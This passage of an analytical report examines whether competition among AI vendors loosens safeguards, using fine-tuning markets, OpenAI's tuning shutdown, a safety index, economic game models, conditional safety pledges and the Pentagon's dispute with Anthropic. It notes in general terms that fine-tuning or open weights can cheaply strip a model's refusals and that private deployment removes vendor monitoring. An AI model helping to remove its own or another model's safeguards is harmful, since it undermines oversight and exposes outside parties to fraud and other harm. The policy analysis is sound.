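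The complaints come from aggrieved people who may be biased, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the files. Still, customers whose harmless jobs fail and customers whose jobs should fail both have a reason to try a vendor that checks less.

### What customers are paying for

Lower running costs are a large part of the appeal. OpenAI lists shorter instructions among the benefits of tuning, along with the chance to train a small, cheap model to excel at one task. Suppose the bank includes 3,000 tokens of sample translations in each of a million requests a month. At a hypothetical $2 per million tokens, the samples cost $6,000 a month, and a tuned model may not need them. Training can cost far less. In 2024 OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to tune GPT-4o, so one pass through 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each cost $50. The vendor may charge more to run a tuned model, which would reduce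 the saving.

Customers also want better results in a specialty. Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* gives several examples, and all the figures come from Microsoft or its customers:

| Customer | Task | Claimed result of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Analysing its 5G network | Beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at one fiftieth of the cost |
| Alaska Airlines | Classifying aircraft reports | 91% accuracy, better than GPT-6.1 Sol and much cheaper |
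| Optimizely | Writing code for website experiments | Test score rose from 66.1 to 83.6, at about a fifteenth of Sol's cost per successful result |
| Woven by Toyota | Fixing breaches of car-software coding rules | Fixes ready to use in 44% of cases where leading models' fixes had needed human rework |

Woven's figure covers only cases that the other models got wrong, so a buyer can't use it to judge how often the tuned model failed where the others had succeeded. AT&T's saving comes partly from starting with a small model, MAI Code 2 Flash, which Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model than Sol. Tuning made the small model good enough to replace a bigger one, at least on AT&T's own test. None of the figures measures refusals.

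Ownership also attracts customers, especially those with secrets. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral had tuned models for hedge funds in their private programming languages, which the funds keep off outside clouds. Mistral also worked with Ericsson on translating old code, much as the bank wants to do. A company that holds its own weights can also decide when they change. Salamanca described other companies whose products broke when the vendor of a closed model replaced it with a wordier version.

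Judging by the tasks, probably little of this demand has to do with looser safeguards. A model that sorts aircraft reports rarely receives a request it ought to refuse. Vendors are unlikely to advertise weak refusals, so the lack of such advertising isn't evidence either way, but the customers' own accounts fit the same pattern. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a forum user who creates fictional characters says that written instructions couldn't keep a personality consistent. Someone who wants a model without refusals can download open weights and remove the refusals for very little money, so paid vendors have less to gain from courting that customer.

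The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares the safety practices of nine AI companies, describes one exception, the Claude Gov models that Anthropic launched in 2025 for American national security agencies. Anthropic built them to "refuse less" when handling classified material. Fewer refusals were part of the product, but Anthropic did the customising itself and so decided how far to reduce them.

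A customer can weaken oversight without wanting weaker safeguards. For example, a hedge fund that trains a model on its own machines to protect its secrets also prevents the vendor from screening, filtering or monitoring its use of the model. If vendors compete on privacy and ownership, they may give up those safeguards one contract at a time, even if neither side discusses what the model should refuse to do.

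### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI had been one of the biggest sellers of tuning. According to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models in the months since August 2023. On 7 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* notice and a later version of that notice, OpenAI told customers that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages.

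| Date | What OpenAI ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Tuning by organisations that have never tuned before |
| 2 July 2026 | Tuning by organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Use of tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini models |
| 6 January 2027 | All new self-serve tuning jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Use of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, including tuned copies |

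OpenAI announced the last of these shutdowns only in October. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will have less than two weeks to use the tuned model, unless it can arrange dedicated computing capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases.

OpenAI said it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because customers no longer needed it. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This was a quick change from its advice in 2025, when it compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a tuned one to a tailored suit.

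Outsiders offered other explanations. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, argued that tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk, for vendors as well as users. According to Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, a few companies with specialist teams were training models more than ever, while everyone else was improving the instructions and tools around a model. Customers on OpenAI's forum guessed that the company wanted to save money (*OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*) or was short of computing power (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*). They had no inside knowledge, but either explanation would fit the closure of a service that needs its own support and safety checks.

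OpenAI does not appear to have given safety as the reason for the closure. It also offers its gpt-oss models as open weights, which customers can retrain without any screening, so the closure is hard to interpret as an objection to risky tuning.

OpenAI's exit from fine-tuning still doesn't fit the simple claim that competition forces vendors to loosen their safeguards. OpenAI had rivals in tuning and customers who complained about its checks, but it gave up the business instead of relaxing the checks to keep those customers. This is some evidence that a leading vendor can afford to lose customers who want to tune. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had believed the business was worth keeping, but by its own account demand was falling, and it could hope to sell the same customers a newer general model.

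The overall effect on safeguards depends on where the customers go. Those who switch to written instructions on a newer OpenAI model leave its trained refusals intact. Those who move to Microsoft's service face checks similar to OpenAI's. Others will run open-weight models themselves, with no vendor checks. OpenAI's exit could therefore lower the risk from its own models but raise the total risk. There are no public figures on how many customers have taken each route.

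Vendors kept competing for these customers after OpenAI left. Six months later, Microsoft was telling businesses not to rent a generic model, and most of its examples used an OpenAI model as the baseline.

### How the vendors compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an index that includes an indicator of how well companies protect safeguards from fine-tuning. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June.

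| Vendor | Leading model | Its weights | Other open models | Tuning service recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Closed | None | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Closed | gpt-oss | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, existing customers only |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Gemma | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and three Gemini 2.5 models |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | Llama | None |
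| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Closed | Grok 1 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | None |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Open | – | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Open | – | None |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Open | – | None |

The three vendors that offer tuning excluded their leading models from it. Anthropic's tunable model was two years old, and Google's list of tunable models did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro. This limits the harm if tuning breaks a model's refusals, since a weaker model can give less dangerous help. Safety may not be the reason, because a vendor might also hold back its best model to protect its value or need time to add tuning.

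DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone retrain their leading models. The Institute found no safeguards designed to survive retraining (called tamper-resistant safeguards) in these releases or in the older models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba. Customers can tune all of these models as far as they like.

The Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from winter 2025, recorded Meta's leading model as fully open and Google's as tunable through its service. By the following June, Meta's new leading model was closed, Google's new one was not on its tuning list, and OpenAI had begun to withdraw from tuning. None of the eight companies in both editions had made its leading model more open or more tunable. The comparison therefore gives no sign that competition for tuning customers was pulling these vendors towards more permissive terms. But it covers only half a year, and Google may yet add its newer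 models.

The indicator is more useful for recording who releases weights than for judging tuning services. The Institute assumes that tuning on a vendor's platform preserves the core safety guardrails. That is reasonable for filters, but tuning can weaken trained refusals even on the vendor's own servers, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. In the entries for Anthropic and Google, the Institute notes that "safety mitigations are in place" but doesn't show how well they work. It relies mainly on public documents and can't verify what companies tell it.

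The indicator also has no grade of its own. Reviewers decide how much it counts toward a wider grade for current harms, where Z.ai received a C− despite releasing its leading model and xAI received an F despite keeping its own closed. A vendor that improved its tuning checks might therefore keep the same grade.

The nine companies the Institute graded also don't include Microsoft, Amazon or Thinking Machines, which are now among the most eager sellers of customised models. Microsoft's licensed weights became available five months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

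## Economic models of vendors competing on safety

We can't tell from half a year of vendor behaviour whether competition pushes vendors to loosen their safeguards, because too much else changed at the same time. Economists study questions like this with small mathematical games in which each player does whatever earns it the most, given what the others do. The games below show which facts the answer depends on, but they don't measure the pressure on real vendors because most of their numbers are invented.

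### Two vendors and one choice

Suppose two equally capable vendors with strict safety defaults each earn $10 million a year. If only one loosens its defaults, it takes $4 million a year from its rival, because customers like the bank switch to it. Loosening also costs the vendor L, its expected liability and lost reputation. If both loosen, neither wins customers from the other, and each loses L.

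With L = 1 the payoffs are as follows, with vendor A's earnings first in each pair:

| | B keeps strict defaults | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps strict defaults | 10 / 10 | 6 / 13 |
| A loosens | 13 / 6 | 9 / 9 |

Loosening raises A's earnings from 10 to 13 if B stays strict, and from 6 to 9 if B also loosens. A therefore loosens whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 9, when each would have earned 10 if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises for any L between 0 and 4. If L is above 4, neither vendor loosens, even if the other does.

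Both vendors would gain from a floor that applied to both. A floor on A alone would leave A with 6 while B earned 13, so A has good reason to oppose a rule that its rival can escape.

Some customers prefer strict defaults, perhaps because they run a public chatbot and fear bad publicity. Suppose each vendor has careful customers worth k, who move to a strict rival if their vendor loosens its defaults. If only one vendor loosens, its earnings change by 4 − k − L, so loosening is profitable only if 4 − k exceeds L. When L is 1, a k above 3 is enough to keep both vendors strict.

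If careful customers are worth less than that, the outcome depends on what they do when no strict vendor is left. If they keep buying, both vendors loosen as before, but if they would stop using AI, the market can split into one loose vendor and one strict one. With k = 2 and L = 1, a vendor that loosens alone earns 11 and its strict rival earns 8. The rival would earn only 7 if it also loosened, so it stays strict and serves both vendors' careful customers.

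Careful customers can leave only if they notice the loosening, and the bank never tests its tuned model for refusals. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models this problem as an evolutionary game in which users and AI companies gradually adopt the strategies with the highest payoffs. The cost of monitoring is a key factor in whether companies build safe systems, and incentives otherwise let companies shift more and more risk onto users. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) uses a similar game that includes regulators. Some safe development emerges if governments reward regulators who do their job well, provided the AI isn't too risky for users. It also emerges if users trust AI only when its regulator is effective, provided regulation doesn't cost too much. Cheap, public tests of tuned models would lower the cost of monitoring and so raise k, but they would help only against loosening that they can detect.

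Vendors also compete year after year, which can deter them from loosening. Suppose each vendor stays strict until the other loosens, and then loosens for good. With L = 1, a vendor that loosens first gains 3 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. It does better to stay strict if, each year, there is at least a 75% chance that the rivalry will continue on the same terms.

That restraint depends on vendors seeing what their rivals do, so it works better for published settings than for monitoring. Restraint is also harder to maintain in a race for a prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play an idealised AI development race, uses a game in which unsafe work moves a company forward by 1.5 steps a round and safe work by 1. Unsafe work earns more in every round, whatever the other company does. Its only drawback is a growing risk that the company will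 later lose all its own winnings.

Neither that race nor the two-vendor game includes harm to outsiders. Suppose each lax vendor enables fraud that costs strangers 8. The payoff table stays the same, so both vendors still loosen. Loosening lowers their combined earnings from 20 to 18 and costs the strangers 16.

L includes only the part of this harm that the vendor bears. If victims recover a tenth of their losses from the vendor, the fraud adds 0.8 to L. Leaving reputation aside, they would have to recover more than half to push L above 4, which seems unlikely when the victim of a phishing email doesn't know which AI model wrote it. A vendor can lower L further by contract. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that terms of service may include an indemnity clause, which makes one party cover the other's liability. If the customer indemnifies the vendor, the vendor has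 less reason to stay strict.

### How a weak floor can reduce safety

In the two-vendor game, the customer only picks a vendor, but a customer that fine-tunes the model also decides how safe the finished product is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models fine-tuning as a game between a vendor that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist, such as the bank, that adapts it.

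The vendor moves first and raises safety from 0 to β0. The specialist then raises it to β1. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which the vendor receives a share δ and the specialist receives the rest. Each party's costs grow with the square of its own contribution, so every further improvement costs more than the last. Their profits are

U_G = δrβ1 − c0β0² for the vendor, and

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)² for the specialist.

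The specialist keeps adding safety until one more unit costs as much as it earns. Setting the slope of U_D to zero gives (1 − δ)r = 2c1(β1 − β0), so

β1 = β0 + (1 − δ)r / 2c1.

The specialist's contribution doesn't depend on the vendor's. Each unit the vendor adds therefore raises final safety by exactly one unit and earns the vendor δr. It stops where δr = 2c0β0, which gives

β0 = δr / 2c0.

With r = 2, an even split (δ = 0.5), and c0 = c1 = 1, the vendor raises safety to 0.5 and the specialist then raises it to a final level of 1. Each earns 0.75.

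Now suppose a regulator requires specialists to deliver safety of at least 0.9, which is below the 1 the market already delivers, and requires nothing of the vendor. The vendor now knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 on its own if necessary. If the vendor invests nothing, it receives 0.9 in revenue and has no costs, so its profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9. The specialist pays the full cost of 0.81 and keeps a profit of 0.09. Final safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

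| Floor on vendor | Floor on specialist | Vendor reaches | Final safety | Vendor's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a floor between 0.75 and 1 on the specialist alone reduces safety below the unregulated level of 1. With a floor below 0.75, the vendor earns more by investing as it did before the floor. A floor above 1 guarantees more safety than the unregulated market, although the vendor still pushes most of the cost onto the specialist. Adding a floor of 0.5 on the vendor prevents it from investing nothing and brings safety back to 1.

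Slightly higher floors on both parties, as in the last row, raise safety and both profits. The parties couldn't reach that outcome just by promising to. Once the vendor had brought safety to 0.6, the specialist would stop at 1.1 instead of the promised 1.2, because that would earn it 0.85 instead of 0.84. The vendor would earn 0.74, less than it would have without the deal. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation. A company might also ask for rules because they hurt its rivals, so a public call for regulation is weak evidence for this explanation.

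The revenue share in the table is fixed at one half. In the paper, the vendor and the specialist bargain over the share once they know the floors, and a specialist about to lose most of its profit would surely ask for more. With the floor of 0.9, safety still falls if they pick the share that maximises their combined profit. But under Nash bargaining, a standard rule that maximises the product of their profits, safety stays at 1 because the vendor's share falls to about a fifth, so cutting its investment no longer raises its profit. Laufer and colleagues proved that some floor on the specialist backfires for any fixed share between 0 and 1. In their simulations, a floor 2% below the unregulated level backfired under several bargaining rules.

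They also solved 49,686 games in which both parties could invest in performance as well as safety, and found backfiring there too. In another set of examples, they varied the cost of improving both at once. When only the specialist faced a floor, the vendor put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist. A vendor that sells a capable, loosely guarded model and tells customers to add their own filters would fit this pattern.

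Safety falls in this game because each party is free to rely on the other. Competition between vendors isn't the cause, since the game has only one vendor. Competition could lower safety further if a vendor that invests nothing in safety can also undercut its rivals on price.

### Customers who compete with each other

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by adding competition between the customers. In its model, one vendor serves several rival firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The vendor decides how much safety training data to collect, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Each firm then adds its own safety data before deciding how much to sell.

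Accidents make each sale more expensive for the firm. Its cost per unit is

a + b / (f + v^ρ)^s,

where f is the firm's own safety data and v is the vendor's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data from the vendor is less useful for the firm's particular task. The number s sets how quickly accidents fall as the data grows, and b sets how much they cost. The firm adds data until another example costs more than it saves, so the total f + v^ρ settles at a target. If the vendor supplies more, the firm adds less. If the vendor has already reached the target, the firm adds nothing.

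Competition raises the target because a safer firm has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they only move from one firm to another. For five firms with moderately interchangeable products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and s = 1, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

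More competitors don't always bring more safety, because competition also shrinks profits and leaves each firm with less to protect. With the same settings, the target is about 17% lower with five firms than with two. Both results can hold because the 53% figure compares five competing firms with the same five acting together.

The vendor may invest too little in safety. Tsoy assumes that accidents don't damage its reputation or expose it to liability, so it cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. It invests before it negotiates, and the fee gives it only part of the benefit. If the vendor gets half the gain from each deal through a flat fee, ρ is 0.5, and the firms still add some data themselves, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would together pay for more, but each negotiates alone. With enough customers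 the problem can shrink, because the vendor's data helps all of them, and the vendor may invest so much that the firms add no data.

Tsoy found no backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer's earlier game and its less direct treatment of bargaining and competition. The specialist in Laufer's game adds a fixed amount to whatever safety it receives, so any cut by the vendor lowers final safety equally until it reaches the floor. In Tsoy's model, firms make up the difference. If their target is 100 and the vendor cuts its contribution from 40 to 0, they raise theirs from 60 to 100. Final safety stays at 100, so a floor of 90 has no effect.

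The timing of negotiations also matters. In Laufer's model, the vendor agrees its revenue share before it invests, and can then push costs onto the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the vendor negotiates after investing, so it gets a lower fee if it has invested little. A safety floor above the firms' target raises total safety, and the vendor invests at least as much as before. But if the floor is too strict, the firms may stop using AI or the vendor may leave the market.

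Which version fits the bank depends on whether the bank would notice and fill a gap in the vendor's safety work. It probably would if the gap caused wrong answers about COBOL, but probably not if the gap weakened refusals.

Tsoy also considers several competing vendors and concludes that competition would change the fees but not the investment in safety. However, Tsoy's customers want fewer accidents and gain nothing from a vendor that does less to prevent them, whereas in the two-vendor game looser defaults win customers. Tsoy's result is therefore more relevant to safeguards that protect the customer, such as training against bad advice, than to a fraud filter that gets in the customer's way.

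### Rivals with less to lose

Both vendors in the opening game faced the same L, but an established vendor usually has more reputation to lose than a newcomer. Suppose L is 5 for an established vendor and 1 for a newcomer of the same size. The newcomer loosens and earns 13. The established vendor's payoff falls to 6, but it stays strict because loosening too would earn it only 5.

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study how much a looser safety limit helps a newcomer enter the market. They represent AI models as simple statistical predictors that learn from examples. Some examples teach the best answer for performance and others the best answer for safety, and the two partly conflict. Each company picks the mix of examples that performs best without breaching its safety limit. The established company has the tighter limit because the public and regulators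 watch it more closely.

A newcomer with limited data can then outperform an established company with unlimited data. The established company loses some performance by staying within its safety limit, and more data can't recover it. The newcomer performs better if its own errors reduce performance by less than that. It loses this advantage if safety and performance don't conflict, or if both companies face the same limit.

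Jagadeesan and colleagues roughly estimated how much data a newcomer needs to enter the market, using a published estimate of how language models improve with data. When the established company has little data, a newcomer with no safety limit needs about as much. In a middle range, each doubling of the established company's data increases the amount the newcomer needs by only about 68%. Beyond that range, the amount stops growing. If the newcomer also has a safety limit, halving the performance advantage it gets from laxer rules multiplies the data it needs by roughly 8, and by 15 or more as the gap narrows. Even a modest safety floor for newcomers could therefore make entry much harder, which a regulator worried about monopoly might not want.

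In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, average safety falls because customers move to a laxer newcomer, as in the example with unequal L. They call this "a race to the bottom for safety", but the established company's limit is fixed. In a real race, the established company would respond to losing customers by accepting more risk to its reputation, but the model doesn't include this response. The newcomer's freedom may also be temporary, since it will attract more scrutiny as it grows.

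### Openness and customer loyalty

A vendor may also give up safeguards as a result of deciding how open to make its AI model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this decision for a vendor that expects a rival. Openness here covers documentation, tools, usage rights and access to weights. Customers use an open model more because it is cheaper to adapt, but the published material also makes it easier to adapt a rival's model later.

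Experience works in the vendor's favour. A customer that has spent a year adapting one vendor's model knows its quirks, and at least some of that knowledge is worthless elsewhere. The customer stays if its experience saves at least as much as the published material would save it with the rival's model. The vendor sets a fee and a level of openness with this in mind. The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's illustrations, where openness can range from 0 to 1.5:

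| Value of experience with the vendor's model | Vendor's first fee | Openness | When the rival arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.10) | 2.5 | 1.50 | The customer leaves |
| Medium (0.20) | 2.5 | 0.33 | The customer stays |
| High (0.25) | 0.5 | 1.29 | The customer stays |

When experience is worth little, the vendor would have to give up too much to keep the customer, so it opens up fully to encourage use, charges a high fee and lets the customer go. When experience is worth a moderate amount, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the vendor sharply restricts openness to do so. When experience is worth a lot, the vendor cuts the fee so that the customer builds up experience quickly, and it can then be fairly open again.

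In the middle row, fear of a rival makes the vendor less open. If the vendor does this by keeping its weights on its own machines, it also keeps the safeguards around the model. Competition can therefore preserve safeguards even if nobody at the vendor is thinking about safety. In the other two rows, competition can have the opposite effect, so predicting a vendor's openness requires knowing how hard it would be for customers to switch.

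A law that required full openness would have mixed effects. In the high-experience case, the vendor could no longer hold on to the customer, so it would have no reason to offer the low fee. The initial harm from the higher fee could outweigh the later gain from easier switching. But Xu and colleagues count only profits and benefits to users, and say that a full assessment would also have to include safety. A lower openness score doesn't always mean stronger safeguards, since a vendor can withhold documentation and still let customers turn off the filters.

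### If tuning removes safety and strangers pay

Both supply-chain games assume that customers can only make a model safer, although real fine-tuning often weakens refusals. In Laufer's game, the specialist can't go below the safety level it receives, and in Tsoy's formula, every extra example increases safety.

Suppose only half of the vendor's safety survives tuning in the unregulated version of Laufer's game. A unit of safety work then earns the vendor half as much, so it cuts its investment from 0.5 to 0.25. Tuning removes half of that, leaving 0.125. The specialist still adds 0.5, so final safety drops from 1 to 0.625. Part of the loss comes from tuning and part from the vendor's lower investment.

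A floor of 0.5 on the vendor's original model, which restored full safety earlier, now raises safety only to 0.75. Getting back to 1 would require a floor of 1 on the vendor, which would eliminate its profit. A rule that applies only to the original model could therefore be expensive and still leave the tuned version weak on safety. The vendor might do better to spend the money on filters or on checks after tuning.

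The supply-chain games also assume that safety is profitable. Laufer's parties earn revenue from each unit, and Tsoy's firms bear the cost of their accidents. If a firm bears only a quarter of the harm, its target in Tsoy's model falls by half (with s = 1). If it bears none, it has no reason to add safety data and won't pay the vendor to add it. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks.

Liability can make companies account for harm to outsiders, but it may matter who is liable. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from firms to the vendor would change only the fee, because the vendor would charge more. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little.

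The disagreement depends on what a contract can cover. In Tsoy's version, the vendor and the firm negotiate the firm's safety work along with the fee, so the vendor can insist on it. A vendor that can't see whether the bank tests its tuned model can't enforce a promise to test it, so Shavell's warning applies. In both cases, the person who receives the phishing email isn't part of the negotiation.

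The harm from one vendor's permissiveness can also fall on a stricter vendor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed ones. One vendor's openness could therefore weaken a competitor's safeguards even if the competitor changes nothing. None of these games includes that effect, which would make strictness less valuable as rivals became more permissive.

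| Assumption | Predicted effect on safeguards |
|---|---|
| Looser settings win customers and cost the vendor little | All vendors loosen |
| Enough careful customers can detect loosening and leave | Vendors stay strict, or the market splits |
| Vendors can see each other's settings and expect to compete for years | Vendors can stay strict without a rule |
| Newcomers risk less reputation | Newcomers are laxer and gain customers, while established vendors may stay strict |
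| Customers pay for accidents and fill gaps left by the vendor | Competing customers invest more than would maximise their industry's profit |
| Tuning erodes the vendor's work | The vendor invests less |
| Strangers bear the harm and can't recover it | Vendors and customers both invest too little |

Nobody has measured L or k for a real AI vendor, so the models can't be used to estimate how strong the pressure is, but they suggest that it differs between safeguards. A bank that pays for its chatbot's bad advice will look for a vendor that prevents it. But the bank loses nothing when a weaker fraud filter lets some other customer write phishing emails, and it may prefer the weaker filter because it blocks fewer harmless requests. A vendor competing for the bank's business would tend to strengthen the safeguards that protect customers and loosen the ones that protect everyone else.

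## What AI vendors have done under competitive pressure

AI vendors have loosened several safeguards since 2024. Three pressures can lead a vendor to do this, although critics usually blame competition. The vendor may be competing for customers, or it may fear falling behind in building more capable models, even if no customer has asked for the change. A government may also push for the change, and it can make threats that a customer such as a bank cannot.

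Each pressure would need a different remedy. Requiring minimum safeguards from every vendor that sells to banks would stop any of them from winning a bank's business by dropping a filter. It wouldn't slow a race to train the next model, which may include companies in other countries. A government that wants looser safeguards for its own use is unlikely to require minimum safeguards in what it buys.

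### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did.

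On 24 February 2026, Anthropic changed the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

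The policy now requires Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

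This is a loosening, but it has more to do with competition to build more capable models than with competition for customers. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons unrelated to rivals. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it might have needed a level of security that nobody can currently achieve. It promised to maintain or improve its existing filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, so a bank using Anthropic's model Claude would probably have noticed no difference.

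OpenAI had made its own policy conditional ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

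Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. The clause might also discourage loosening, since a rival gains less by dropping a safeguard if it expects OpenAI to do the same. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Neither covers most of what a bank would negotiate, so either company could relax a filter against ordinary fraud without changing its policy.

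The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index showed no drift towards more permissive tuning. However, its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. Several of the seven reviewers are known for their worries about catastrophic risk, which may have affected the grades. The finding about commitments is harder to dispute, at least for Anthropic, which says it can no longer promise to follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

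The four companies may have moved together because each was watching the others. They may also have found separately that their early promises were too hard to keep, or all noticed that the US government was losing interest in AI safety. Companies had earlier raised their standards by imitating each other. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months of its 2023 policy, and that some companies later added filters against bioweapons like its own. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the order of events is consistent with its account.

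Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said its business customers decide how the models are "fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. It also objected to a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral's first point holds for safeguards that protect the customer, but a customer who wants to send phishing emails won't add a control against phishing. Its second point is a fair objection to letting a few vendors set the limits, but it doesn't follow that each customer should set its own limits.

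### Filters that start switched off

Default filters affect customers immediately, unlike the pledges, which are mostly about future models. In September 2024, Google told developers it would stop applying its adjustable content filters by default to the newest versions of Gemini 1.5, so they could choose settings that suited them. Some protections, such as those for child safety, stayed on for everyone. Microsoft's default that year was much stricter, and customers needed approval to turn the filters off.

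Google's change looks more like competition for customers than the weakened pledges do, because it altered a setting that developers deal with directly and Google justified it by citing their needs. It is still weak evidence of competitive pressure, because developers had long complained about over-refusal and Google might have responded even without competitors. Microsoft, meanwhile, kept selling with its filters on.

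Some companies also sell access to hosted models stripped of their refusals.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The clearest case of a customer bargaining over safeguards involves the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025, the department signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

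Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for this customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see how the department used the model.

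In autumn 2025, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

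When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. A bank that disliked a vendor's filters could tell it much the same.

Hegseth then threatened to use government powers that a customer such as a bank doesn't have. If Anthropic didn't accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

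Anthropic kept both contract bans. The revised safety policy it released on the day of the meeting covers catastrophic risks, though the timing made it easy to see the policy and the meeting as a single retreat.

#### What the rivals signed

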